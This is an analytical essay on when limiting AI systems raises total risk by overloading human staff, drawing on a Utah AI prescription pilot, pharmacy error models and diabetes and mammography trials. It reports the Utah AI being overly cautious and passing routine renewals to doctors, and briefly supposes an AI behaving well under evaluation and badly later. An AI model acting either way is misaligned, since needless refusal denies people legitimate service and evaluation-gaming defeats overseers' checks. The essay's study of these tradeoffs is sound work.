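# When restricting AI capability raises total risk by loading more work onto humans

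## What it means to restrict an AI system, and where the work goes

A capability restriction is any deliberate limit on what an AI system is able or allowed to do. Developers, employers and governments impose such limits to prevent errors and misuse. People or other tools then do the tasks the system would have done, or no one does them. People also make errors, and they make more when they are overloaded or out of practice. Specialists in medicine, aviation and environmental regulation have studied versions of this problem for decades, but it is newer for AI and there is less evidence.

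If a hospital forbids its AI system to process routine prescriptions, pharmacists must process them by hand. Before a drug reaches a patient, according to *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System*, a pharmacist checks each order against the patient's kidney function, age, weight, allergies and other medicines, and considers the dose, route, frequency and duration. Gorbach (2013), in *Evaluating Risk Factors to Commit Medication Errors in Hospital Pharmacy Operations*, counted 1,887,751 such orders in one year at an institution with 50 pharmacists, more than 5,000 a day. If an AI system had been handling half of them, a ban would double the number each pharmacist has to check.

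The ban can also prevent harmful renewals. A doctor discussing automatic refills told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that patients' conditions have often changed when they come back after six months. A blood thinner that was safe in spring can be dangerous by autumn if the patient has developed a stomach ulcer. An AI system that renews the prescription without learning of the ulcer makes the kind of error the hospital wants to avoid.

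### Four kinds of restriction

The hospital could have limited its system in several ways, and they differ in what they leave for people to do.

- Removing a skill. A developer can leave a subject out of a model's training, train the model to "forget" it, or train it to refuse requests of a given type. The loss follows the model wherever anyone installs it, and the hospital cannot reverse it. It may also spill over into harmless tasks, which is one part of the alignment tax, the extra cost of an aligned AI system over an unaligned one.
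- Withholding tools and permissions, also known as containment. The model can still assess a prescription but has no access to the pharmacy's ordering system. Security engineers have long applied the same idea to human staff under the name "least privilege": each person gets only the access that the job needs.
- Requiring human sign-off. The system does the work, and nothing happens until a person approves it.
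- Deploying a weaker model, or none. The hospital might keep an older program that flags known drug interactions and does nothing else. Minimal-capability deployment turns this choice into a standing policy: always use the least capable AI that will do the job, or no AI.

Real programmes combine different kinds of restriction. Since January 2026, Utah residents have been able to renew prescriptions for about 190 medicines through an AI service called Doctronic, at $4 per renewal (Nonalgorithmic, *Who renews your prescription?*, 2026). The state waived some of its rules to allow the trial and set others. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the system may not issue new prescriptions, handle controlled drugs or change a treatment plan, and in the first phase a licensed practitioner must authorise every request. Human review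 is then reduced in steps. Doctors review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the renewals are issued and the next 1,000 afterwards. From then on, the system calls a clinician only when its own rules require one. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reported that 11 members of the state's medical licensing board had asked for a halt to the whole programme.

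### Where displaced work goes

Displaced work is work the AI would have done without the restriction. People do much of it themselves, as in the hospital. The Utah figures suggest how large this share can be even when the aim is automation. Of 2,317 refill requests between January and September, the AI completed fewer than 600. The published figures don't show what happened to the other three-quarters, but Zach Boyd, who heads the state's AI office, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the system had been overly cautious and often passed uncontroversial decisions to doctors.

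Other work turns into checking. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the pilot's first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Out of every 100 requests, then, doctors reviewed 72 proposed renewals and disagreed with six or seven. Those few may have justified the effort. The company's own physicians supplied the data, the sample was small, and a disagreement is not always an AI error. The state office's early update put the reported cases between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". Still, checking is repetitive labour in which the right answer is nearly always yes. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that when every action requires human approval,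 usually either the human becomes a rubber stamp or a less safe competitor that skips the approval wins the market.

Work can also move to another tool, sometimes a worse one. A pharmacist who isn't allowed to use the hospital's AI might use older software instead, or ask a general chatbot on a private phone, where the hospital has no record of the question and no control over the quality of the answer.

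Some work also gets done late or not at all. Inspectors of US hospitals expect a pharmacist to review nearly every medication order in advance, but they accept exceptions for critically ill patients because waiting for the review could itself cause harm. Outside hospitals, the delay may be indefinite. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) lists provider shortages and cost as the obstacles the pilot is meant to address. A patient with no doctor nearby and no time off work may go without blood-pressure medication. This harm is the easiest to overlook because nobody files an incident report when medication is never dispensed.

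### Total risk, load and tail risk

Total risk is the expected harm from the whole system of machines and people, including harm from work left undone. Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. A ban that prevents ten AI errors a month but causes twelve equally serious human errors therefore raises total risk, even if all twelve are kinds of errors that pharmacists have always made.

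Load is the work demanded of staff divided by what they can do in the time available. A pharmacist who can properly check 60 orders an hour and receives 45 has a load of 0.75. Another 20 orders an hour raise it to 1.08, and then either the queue grows or the checks get shorter. Gorbach found that the error rate rose with the number of orders per pharmacist (p = 0.007, so chance alone would rarely produce so strong a pattern), while the pharmacists' age and years of experience made no significant difference. The study rests on only 92 errors, all from voluntary reports, and busy shifts may differ from quiet ones in other ways. In a Nebraska survey, *Health Information Technology Use and Patient Safety*, a third of pharmacists had been involved in at least one error in the previous six months, and the pharmacists blamed most problems on workload and the rushing it caused.

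Tail risk is the chance of a rare failure so large that it dominates expected harm. A system with a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of a failure that kills 100,000 people has an expected toll of ten deaths a year. Yet in almost every year nobody dies, so a decade without deaths is very little evidence that the danger is absent.

### Risk-risk tradeoffs and the disuse of automation

In *Risk versus Risk* (1995), Graham and Wiener collected cases in which a measure against one hazard produced another, such as air-pollution controls that generate hazardous solid waste. They call the original hazard the "target risk" and the new one the "countervailing risk". For the hospital, the target risk is AI error, and the countervailing risk is the extra errors and delays by its pharmacists.

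Airbags show why the sizes of the benefit and the harm matter more than the existence of a tradeoff. *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (Wiener, 1998) cites US government figures showing that, up to 1997, driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, while passenger-side airbags had saved 164 people and killed 32 children. That is about 79 lives saved per death on the driver side and about five on the passenger side. Both helped on balance, but the case for redesigning the passenger-side airbag was far stronger.

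Graham and Wiener picture the choice as a curve, with protection against the target risk on one axis and protection against the countervailing risk on the other. Weakening an airbag is a move along the curve, since fewer children die but fewer adults survive. A "smart" airbag that protects both shifts the curve outward. A hospital has the same two options. It can change how many prescriptions the AI handles, which trades one sort of error for another, or look for a better division of labour, perhaps with the AI taking the clear cases and an unhurried pharmacist taking the doubtful ones.

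Wiener also distinguishes side effects from triage, though displaced work tends to involve both. A treatment has side effects even if the supply of medicine is unlimited, whereas triage arises because care for one patient takes time from another. A ban on AI processing can do harm in both ways. Even a rested pharmacist makes some errors that the AI would not have made, and a pharmacist busy with routine orders has less time for difficult ones. Hiring more staff fixes the time shortage but doesn't change the ordinary error rate.

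Wiener argues that sensible institutions overlook countervailing risks mainly because responsibility is fragmented. The committee that approves AI tools is responsible for AI errors, the pharmacy manager is responsible for the queue, and it may be nobody's job to add the two together. He still thinks three decades of US risk regulation almost certainly did more good than harm, and he warns that people exaggerate some of the tradeoffs they claim. He also insists on counting only the change in risk, so the harm from the hospital's ban is how many more errors pharmacists make than the AI would have made on the same orders, weighted by severity.

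A second term, disuse, comes from the study of automation. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), distinguish misuse, or overreliance on a machine, from disuse, or neglect and underuse of one. Disuse often begins with false alarms, often because real danger is rare enough that false alarms outnumber true ones. Suppose one order in 1,000 is dangerous, and an alarm catches every dangerous order but also goes off for 5% of the safe ones. Staff then get roughly 50 false alarms for each true one, and before long they ignore the alarm or switch it off, even when an order is dangerous.

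In that account, the operator chooses not to use the machine. A restriction is the same choice made higher up, by a manager, a developer or a regulator, and it counts as disuse only if the machine would have lowered total risk. Often it would not have. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that looked accurate in its maker's tests. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave physicians too many false alerts, so hospitals would lose little by switching off such a tool. Part of the problem was that the model had learned from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, information that comes too late to be useful.

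### The two claims

The claim is that some restrictions on AI raise total risk. This is most likely when the displaced work is large compared with the spare capacity of the staff who take it on, the AI makes no more errors on that work than those staff would under their new load, the failures the restriction prevents are of ordinary size, and delay does harm. Most restrictions may still be wise.

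One objection to this argument is that human error is familiar, bounded and correctable, while the failures of capable AI may be none of these. A tired pharmacist harms one patient at a time, and a colleague is unlikely to make the same mistake in the same hour, but a fault in a model that a thousand hospitals share can appear in all of them at once. Pharmacies have also had generations to develop second checks, licensing and liability rules around human error. A sufficiently capable AI might behave well under evaluation and badly later, so its good record would be poor evidence of its safety. If such a failure could be catastrophic, it is reasonable to accept a modest, steady amount of human error to avoid it, and a comparison of everyday mistakes on both sides omits the most important risk.

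The evidence only partly supports describing human error as "familiar and bounded". In a London teaching hospital, *The incidence and severity of errors in pharmacist-written discharge medication orders* found ten errors in 4,258 orders, or 0.2%, and the physician who rated them thought none could cause harm, which fits the description. But that rate is 235 errors per 100,000 orders, while Gorbach's figure was 4.87. The London study covered writing orders and Gorbach's covered verifying them, but the two also counted errors differently. The London team re-examined every order, while Gorbach had only what staff chose to report, and familiar errors can go largely uncounted that way. The total harm in a system run by people is not small either. Wiener cites a Harvard study of some 30,000 hospital records which, scaled up to the whole United States, implied more than 150,000 deaths a year from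 injuries caused by medical care, though many of those injuries were side effects of treatment and not mistakes.

The other half of the opposing claim is harder to test. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its developer's or user's intent with disastrous results, a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. They regard deception by AI models as an engineering problem and expect people to keep control of consequential decisions. People who take superintelligence seriously reject that confidence. The disagreement matters much more for some restrictions than for others. A ban on AI handling routine refills removes little tail risk, because a system that can only renew an existing prescription for a listed drug has few ways to cause a catastrophe. The opposing claim is strongest for limits on an AI agent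 with broad access to critical computer systems. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that estimates of catastrophic AI risk have no solid basis and that the benefits a restriction gives up can't be reliably quantified, which makes it hard for either camp to prove its case.

Evidence on the everyday part of the question is better. It includes randomised trials that changed how much of a job the machine did, episodes in which automation suddenly disappeared, accident investigations and operating records from transport, experiments on people who check or take over from machines, and tests of how much ability AI models lose through safety training. Most of it concerns older automation such as autopilots, alarms and hospital software, with comparatively little on frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. Findings about human fatigue and lost practice probably apply to frontier AI too, since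 the people are much the same. Findings about how machines fail apply less well, because a general-purpose model's job is not narrow and fixed like an autopilot's. Utah's pilot programme is one of the few direct records of a modern AI system working under explicit limits, but about three months in, the state's AI office had no robust evidence of benefit, having left most outcome measures to later phases. The published agreement rates compare the AI with the doctors who reviewed it, so they do not show how often those doctors, or busier ones, would have been wrong on the same requests.

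## A model of total risk: when a restriction helps and when it adds harm

A hospital that limits its AI system trades one set of errors for another, and a short formula shows what the trade depends on. Suppose N tasks arrive each day. The AI does a share a of them and people do the rest. Then:

total risk = N[a·eA·LA + (1−a)·eH(u)·LH] + C(a)

Here eA is the share of the AI's tasks that it gets wrong, and LA is the average harm from one of those errors. eH is the human error rate, and LH is the average harm from a human error. C is the expected catastrophic loss.

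The human error rate depends on load, u. If staff can do S tasks a day, then u = (1−a)N/S. A restriction lowers a, which reduces the AI's errors in direct proportion and may also reduce C. But it also gives people more tasks, which raises u and can make them less accurate on all their work, including the tasks they already had.

The formula holds only up to a load of 1. Above that, staff cannot finish the day's work, and the formula must include another term for the harm from unfinished tasks.

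### The break-even condition

Suppose a restriction moves D tasks a day to people who already had H tasks of their own, and their load rises from u0 to u1. Expected catastrophic loss falls from C0 to C1. The restriction raises total risk if:

D·eH(u1)·LH + H·[eH(u1) − eH(u0)]·LH > D·eA·LA + (C0 − C1)

The left side is the harm from people's errors on the displaced tasks, plus the harm from the extra errors they now make on their old tasks. The right side is the harm from the AI errors avoided, plus the reduction in expected catastrophic loss.

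Comparing human and AI accuracy leaves out the extra errors staff make on their existing tasks when a restriction gives them more work. There are no extra errors if the staff have spare capacity, but there can be many if they are already busy.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A pharmacy has 1,000 tasks a day and staff who can do 800. The AI makes errors on 2% of its tasks. People make errors on 1% of theirs up to a load of 0.7. Above that, their error rate rises linearly, reaching 3% at a load of 1. We assume that every error does the same harm and, for now, that there is no risk of catastrophe.

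| Tasks done by AI | Tasks done by people | Staff capacity | Load | Human error rate | AI errors | Human errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 400 | 800 | 0.5 | 1% | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| 440 | 560 | 800 | 0.7 | 1% | 8.8 | 5.6 | 14.4 |
| 400 | 600 | 800 | 0.75 | 1.33% | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| 300 | 700 | 800 | 0.875 | 2.17% | 6 | 15.2 | 21.2 |
| 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 0.7 | 1% | 6 | 7 | 13 |

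Cutting the AI from 600 tasks to 300 raises total daily errors from 16 to about 21, even though an unhurried pharmacist is twice as accurate as the AI. The cut prevents six AI errors, but pharmacists then make 6.5 errors on the 300 tasks they take over and 4.7 more than before on the tasks they already had.

A milder restriction, which leaves the AI with 440 tasks, lowers the total to 14.4 and just uses up the staff's slack. Just past that point, each further task given to people adds about 0.057 errors, nearly three times what it would add if the AI did it. Most of that increase comes from people becoming slightly less accurate on several hundred other tasks. By the time the AI is down to 400 tasks, the added errors have cancelled the gain.

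If staff capacity rises to 1,000, the same cut to 300 tasks gives 13 errors, the lowest total in the table. Whether the restriction is safe therefore depends on a staffing decision that the committee approving AI tools may have no say in. If the hospital banned the AI outright and hired nobody, staff working at full load would make 24 errors a day and leave another 200 tasks undone.

The result also depends on the assumed error rates. With 800 tasks of capacity, the cut to 300 adds errors only if people err on more than 1.43% of tasks at a load of 0.875. The same cut would reduce errors if the AI's error rate were above about 3.7%.

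### Delay grows faster than load

Overload also makes people wait, and a late prescription can do harm even if it is correct. The simplest queue formula covers one worker who takes tasks in order of arrival, with both the arrivals and the time each task takes varying at random. The average wait before work starts is:

wait = average task time × u/(1−u)

The average wait equals the time of one task at a load of 0.5 and seven times that at 0.875. Suppose the pharmacy has ten pharmacists, each with a separate queue, and a task takes six minutes. Raising the load from 0.5 to 0.875 increases the work per person by three-quarters, but the average wait rises from six minutes to 42.

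Waits are longest when each pharmacist has a separate queue. If all ten draw from one shared queue, the standard formula for several workers gives an average wait of about three seconds at a load of 0.5 and about three minutes at 0.875. This formula and the one for separate queues both describe long-run averages, and a shift that starts with an empty queue may end before the queue reaches its average. Still, in any queue with irregular arrivals, waits grow faster than load, because capacity that looks wasted on an average day is needed to absorb busy hours.

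### Adding the time people spend checking

If the restriction is a sign-off rule, the AI keeps its tasks but people have to check its output. Let t be the time needed to check one AI output, as a fraction of the time needed to do the task, and let q be the share of AI errors that the checker catches. Load becomes u = N[(1−a) + a·t]/S, and AI errors fall to N·a·eA·(1−q).

Suppose the AI still does 600 tasks, the staff can do 800, and a check takes a quarter as long as the task. The checks take as much staff time as 150 tasks and raise load to 0.69, which is within the staff's slack. If the checkers catch half of the AI's errors, the daily total falls from 16 to 10.

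If each check takes half as long as the task, load rises to 0.875, the same as when the hospital cut the AI to 300 tasks. People now make 8.7 errors on their own 400 tasks instead of four. The checkers must catch 39% of the AI's errors to bring the total back to 16. If they catch half, the total is 14.7, so the rule still helps, but much less. The calculation favors checking because it treats q as fixed. A hurried checker probably catches less, and may sometimes overrule a correct AI output.

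### Adding a small chance of catastrophe

The cut from 600 AI tasks to 300, with no new staff, adds about 5.2 errors a day. Suppose a catastrophe would do as much harm as a million ordinary errors. The cut then lowers total risk only if it reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than 5.2 in a million each day, or roughly 1 in 530 each year. If a catastrophe would do as much harm as ten million errors, the threshold falls to roughly 1 in 5,300 each year.

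These probabilities are too small for the hospital to check from its own records. It would need about 1,600 years without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the annual chance is below 1 in 530. Many hospitals together could accumulate that much experience, but only if their systems fail independently, and copies of the same model may not. People disagree sharply about how large these probabilities are for advanced AI, and the formula can't resolve that disagreement.

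How much a restriction reduces the chance of catastrophe matters more than how high that chance was to begin with. If the danger is proportional to the number of tasks the AI does, halving its tasks halves the danger, and the chance beforehand must have been above 1 in 265 a year for the restriction to lower total risk. But if the danger comes from the AI having any access to the ordering system, halving its tasks may barely change it, and the hospital would then have the extra human errors with almost no added protection. Withdrawing one dangerous permission, such as the power to change dosing rules for every patient, might remove most of C while adding almost no work for people.

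If a thousand hospitals make the same cut, together they add about 5,200 errors a day, and the fair comparison is with a catastrophe that strikes all of them.

### Where estimates of human error come from

The human error rate at each load, eH(u), is the hardest part of the formula to fill in. Gorbach found that pharmacists made more errors when they had more orders, which suggests that the curve slopes upward but doesn't show how steeply or where it bends. Some measurements of how overload affects patients come from hospitals that lost their computers to ransomware. For most jobs, nobody has measured the curve, so safety engineers use general methods known as human reliability analysis instead.

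The oldest of these methods is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, or THERP. According to Boring's *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (2012), Alan Swain introduced it in 1962. His group at Sandia Laboratories collected data on human error mainly to make the assembly of US nuclear weapons more reliable. Swain later adapted the method to nuclear power stations, and its full handbook came out in 1983.

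*Review of human reliability assessment methods* (Bell and Holroyd, 2009) describes how an analyst splits a job into steps and looks up a basic error probability for each one. The analyst then adjusts these figures for conditions such as stress, allows for one error making the next more likely, and adds up the probabilities of all the sequences that end in failure. Ten independent steps with an error probability of 0.1% each give a total of about 1%. Boring puts the usual range for skilled actions at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, so the invented pharmacists' 1% error rate is at the top of that range.

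The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, or HEART, is quicker. Its inventor, J. C. Williams, sorted all work into nine generic types, each with a basic error rate, and listed 38 conditions that make errors more likely. The formula is:

error probability = basic rate × [(M1−1)·P1 + 1] × [(M2−1)·P2 + 1] × …

M is the most that a condition can multiply the error rate, and P is the analyst's judgement, from 0 to 1, of how fully the condition applies. In an example from Bell and Holroyd, an operator follows a procedure to restore a system to its original state, a task with a basic error rate of 0.003. Inexperience has a maximum multiplier of 3 and applies at 0.4, so it multiplies the rate by 1.8. A technique opposite to the usual one multiplies it by the full 6, and misjudgement of the risk multiplies it by 3.4. Together, these conditions raise the error rate from three in 1,000 to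 about one in nine (0.11).

HEART's maximum multiplier for a shortage of time is 11. HPOG's *Human reliability analysis*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry, gives a basic failure rate of 0.16 for a complex task that needs a high level of skill. Multiplying that by 11 gives 1.76, but a probability can't exceed 1, so the analyst treats failure as certain. The pharmacy example's rise from 1% to 3% matches a time shortage at only 0.2 of its full effect, which gives a multiplier of (11−1) × 0.2 + 1 = 3.

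Analysts who use SPAR-H, a method developed for the US nuclear regulator, start with a basic failure rate of 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. They multiply these rates by factors for eight influences, including time, stress, complexity and training. If time is barely adequate, the multiplier is 10, and if time is inadequate, they set the probability of failure to 1. For a diagnosis made under extreme stress (5), in a highly complex situation (5) and with barely enough time (10), the multiplication gives 2.5, which a correction formula reduces to about 0.72.

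These numbers have weaker support than their precision suggests. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) traces the multiplier for barely adequate time to a THERP table of how quickly a control room must diagnose a fault. "Nominal" time corresponds to 30 minutes and "barely adequate" to 20, so losing ten minutes multiplies the error rate by ten. Other SPAR-H values, including some that lower the error rate, came from expert judgement. The paper also acknowledges that the influences may not multiply or act independently of one another.

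Bell and Williams (2016) reviewed HEART more recently in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, though Williams invented the method. They searched about 25,000 papers and found 180 that had usable error counts and at least ten participants in each experimental condition. They left 32 of HEART's 38 error-producing conditions unchanged, some because new evidence supported them and others only because they found nothing to contradict the old figure. They are more confident about the ranking of these conditions than about the size of each effect. For example, time pressure clearly increases errors more than boredom, which multiplies them by about 1.4.

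### How well the methods predict

Bell and Holroyd report the most favourable test. Barry Kirwan and colleagues asked 30 practitioners to estimate error probabilities for 30 tasks whose true rates the researchers knew. Ten used THERP, ten used HEART and ten used a third method. With each method, the estimates correlated significantly with the true values. The researchers judged the accuracy reasonable but found that practitioners had room to apply all three methods more consistently.

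A harder test followed in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014). Fourteen real operating crews handled simulated nuclear power station accidents in Norway, and 13 teams of analysts predicted how well the crews had done without seeing the results. All 14 crews found and isolated a ruptured steam generator when the instruments worked normally, but seven failed to do so when they lost the radiation readings that would have pointed to the rupture.

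The teams' estimates for the same event varied widely, and several were too optimistic about the hardest events. Many teams also ranked the events in the wrong order of difficulty. No method was consistently cautious, so a regulator cannot rely on any of them to avoid underestimating risk. The study had only 14 crews, so it provides little evidence about rare errors, which matter most in a pharmacy. A follow-up by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in a US simulator led to broadly similar conclusions.

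These methods help identify the conditions in which people are likely to fail, but they are too rough to decide a case like the pharmacy's, where the answer changes if the human error rate at a load of 0.875 is 1.4% rather than 2.2%. A hospital considering a restriction would learn more by auditing a sample of its own orders on quiet and busy days.

### When a weaker AI makes people try harder

In the model so far, people's accuracy depends only on how busy they are. It may also depend on how hard they try, and a person with a very good AI has less reason to try. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) built an economic model of this effect in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. If they are right, a restriction could improve human work as well as displace it.

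In the model, an organisation must choose between several projects without knowing which is good. An AI identifies the good project with probability E, and an employee does so with probability e. Effort by the employee raises e, but each further increase in effort is more unpleasant than the last. The employee and the organisation want slightly different things, because the employee gains b from a personal favourite but only βb from the project that is best for the organisation, where β is at most 1.

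If the AI has the final say, the employee's findings matter only when the AI finds nothing, so the reward for extra effort is (1−E)b. If the employee has the final say, the reward is (1−βE)b, which is at least as large. The employee therefore works harder when they have the final say, but in both cases works less as the AI improves, which Athey and colleagues call falling "asleep at the wheel".

A simple version of the model shows how much this can matter. If b is 1, the cost of effort is e²/2 and the AI has the final say, the employee's effort is 1−E. With the value of the best project set to 1, the organisation's expected payoff is E + α(1−E)², where α is the value to the organisation of the employee's favourite project. If α is 0.8 and there is no AI, the employee always finds out and the payoff is 0.8. An AI that succeeds 37.5% of the time lowers the payoff to 0.69, because the employee's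 reduced effort loses more than the AI adds. The organisation does better with the AI than without it only if the AI succeeds more than 75% of the time.

An organisation with a middling AI might therefore do better to weaken it or to leave people in charge. Susan Athey told Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, that it can be right to let people decide even when the AI would decide better, because they then pay attention (*When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI*, 2020). The model also allows for an "antagonistic" AI, whose recommendations the employee dislikes enough to work hard at finding an alternative. But a near-perfect AI should make the decisions itself, and if people's effort responds only weakly to the AI's quality, a better AI is always an improvement.

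The paper is theoretical and has no data on how strongly real employees respond. In the pharmacy example, greater effort would have to cut the human error rate at a load of 0.875 by about a third just to keep the restriction from raising total risk. That seems like a large improvement to expect from people who have just taken on 75% more work. Employees in the model can always choose to try harder, but a pharmacist with a growing queue may not have time. The effect is more plausible where staff have slack, but the restriction was already less likely to do harm there.

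### What the model leaves out

The formula treats all tasks as alike, but a sensible hospital gives the AI the easy ones first. The AI's error rate of 2% on easy orders might be much higher on the orders that pharmacists keep, so comparing the two raw error rates doesn't show whether the AI is better or worse at the job. The effect of a restriction also depends on which tasks it sends back to pharmacists. If the 300 displaced orders are quick ones that take half the usual time, load rises only to 0.69 and total errors fall to 13, without any new staff. If they are instead the AI's hardest orders and account for ten of its 12 errors, the restriction prevents most of the AI's errors, but if the orders take the usual time, the total is still about 17, slightly worse than before.

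Errors are also correlated, which makes them more harmful without changing their average number. An AI that does 600 tasks a day and averages 12 errors a day might make 12 every day, or none for 49 days and 600 on the fiftieth, when a faulty update makes it misread every dose. A pharmacy can correct 12 errors much more easily than 600. Correlation also weakens checking, because a checker who finds the same cases confusing as the AI does will miss the AI's errors there.

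Human errors can be linked too, though less predictably than analysts tend to assume. In the simulator study, every crew that missed the first deadline for an emergency cooling procedure still started it before the reactor core would have been damaged. New information helped them recover as the accident developed. Most teams of analysts had expected that a crew that failed at one step would be likely to fail at the next.

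Of the things the model leaves out, changes in staffing are the most likely to alter its answer over time. A hospital that restricts its AI can pay for overtime within days and hire within months, which moves it from the row with 21 errors towards the row with 13. But a manager who sees pharmacists working at a load of 0.5 may decide that there are too many of them. If the manager cuts their capacity from 800 tasks to 500 while the AI is doing 600, load rises to 0.8 and the total to about 19 errors a day. A later restriction that takes the AI down to 300 tasks would then leave 700 for people who can do 500. The same restriction would have been far less dangerous before the cut, when staff could do 800.

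## Randomised trials that changed how much work the machine did

The pharmacy in the worked example is invented, and real organisations that restrict a machine usually change other things at the same time, which makes the effect of the restriction hard to separate out. In a randomised trial, chance decides who keeps the machine, so a later difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the machine. Researchers have rarely taken automation away from people at random, and the nearest case comes from diabetes care.

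### Taking insulin control back from a machine

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to supply it themselves day and night. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over years. Too much can make a person confused or unconscious within hours. Many patients wear a pump that delivers insulin and a sensor that measures glucose every few minutes.

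Brown, Beck and Raghinaru (2020), in *Glycemic Outcomes of Use of CLC Versus PLGS in Type 1 Diabetes*, compared two control programs for the same insulin pump and glucose sensor. The closed-loop program gives more insulin when glucose is heading too high and less when it is heading too low, though the user still has to enter meals and take insulin for them. The simpler program only suspends insulin when it predicts low glucose, so its user has to notice and correct high readings by hand as well as cover meals. Moving someone from the first program to the second is close to a pure capability restriction, because the hardware stays the same and the main loss is the program's ability to add insulin.

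All 109 participants, aged 14 to 72, had just used closed-loop control for six months in an earlier trial. The researchers randomly assigned 54 to keep it and 55 to switch to the simpler program for 13 weeks. Their main measure was time in range, the share of the day with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

| Group | Before the earlier trial | Last 13 weeks of the earlier trial | 13 weeks after random assignment |
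|---|---|---|---|
| Kept closed-loop control | 59.1% | 71.1% | 67.6% |
| Switched to suspend-only | 61.8% | 70.0% | 60.4% |

After adjustment for age, clinic and starting level, the difference was 5.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 8.3), or about 85 minutes a day. Nearly all of that time was spent with high glucose instead. HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over roughly three months, was 7.5% in the group that switched and 7.2% in the group that didn't.

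Time spent with low glucose hardly differed between the groups. Both spent about 0.3% of the time below 54 mg/dL, a dangerous level, compared with 0.7% and 1.1% before the earlier trial. The restriction had left the simpler program's protection against lows in place. Nobody in either group had a severe low or ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood. The suspend-only group had three milder episodes of high glucose with raised ketones, two after the tubing that delivers the insulin failed and one during an illness. The closed-loop group had none, but three events are too few to show that the program was the cause.

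The 5.9-point difference is probably an underestimate. A software problem interrupted closed-loop control for about four weeks in 50 of the 54 people assigned to keep it. When Brown and colleagues excluded those weeks, the difference rose to 7.5 points (5.3 to 9.8).

In Athey and colleagues' economic model, people may try harder when their machine gets worse. If these patients did, their effort didn't make up for the lost automation, even though staff phoned them after one week and again after two to review their data and adjust their treatment. Some of the work shifted to patients falls at night, when they are asleep and nobody does it, and this is also when closed-loop control had its clearest advantage. The group that switched ended up near its level from before the earlier trial, which suggests that six months of automation had not badly damaged people's own skills. That comparison is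 weaker than the randomised one, though, because some participants had used different equipment before the earlier trial.

### One radiologist or two

In breast screening, the displaced work falls on radiologists, who are in short supply, rather than on patients as in diabetes care. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial, at four sites in south-west Sweden, used AI for part of this work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to reading by two radiologists without AI.

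*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure, in which the AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read the 7.2% that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scans scoring 8 or more, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists were told to look at these marks only at the end of their own reading. The radiologists made the final decision on whether to recall a woman for more tests. They were told to recall anyone in roughly the top 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of that group.

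| Result | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Reading workload fell by 44%. The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Some of them were visible on the earlier scan, so a rise would suggest that the single radiologist was missing more cancers.

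MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to test whether the new method was worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance, here 20% more interval cancers. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) found a ratio of 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.20, so the AI-supported method passed, though it would have failed with a margin of 15%.

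The interval also includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI support prevents interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reported a 12% reduction as a finding, but a difference of 11 cancers among more than 100,000 women could easily be due to chance.

The evidence on sensitivity, the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that screening caught, is firmer. Most of the gain came from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, and little came from the drop in interval cancers. If some of those 76 would never have made anyone ill, the gain overstates the benefit. Hernström and colleagues found that the extra cancers were mostly small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, and they saw no increase in the lowest-grade early changes, which are the most likely to be harmless.

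In the group screened without AI, radiologists did 79% more reading and found fewer cancers, which is what a complete ban would have meant in this programme. The trial is less informative about a milder restriction that keeps the AI but requires two radiologists. MASAI removed the second reader from most scans at the same time as it added the AI's scores and marks, and no group had both AI and two readers. A second radiologist working with the AI might have found still more cancers.

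### What a two-reader rule costs

As of July 2026, the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* include such a restriction. They suggest two readers with AI support and advise against a single reader with AI support. Both recommendations are conditional, and the experts who made them rate the certainty of the evidence as very low.

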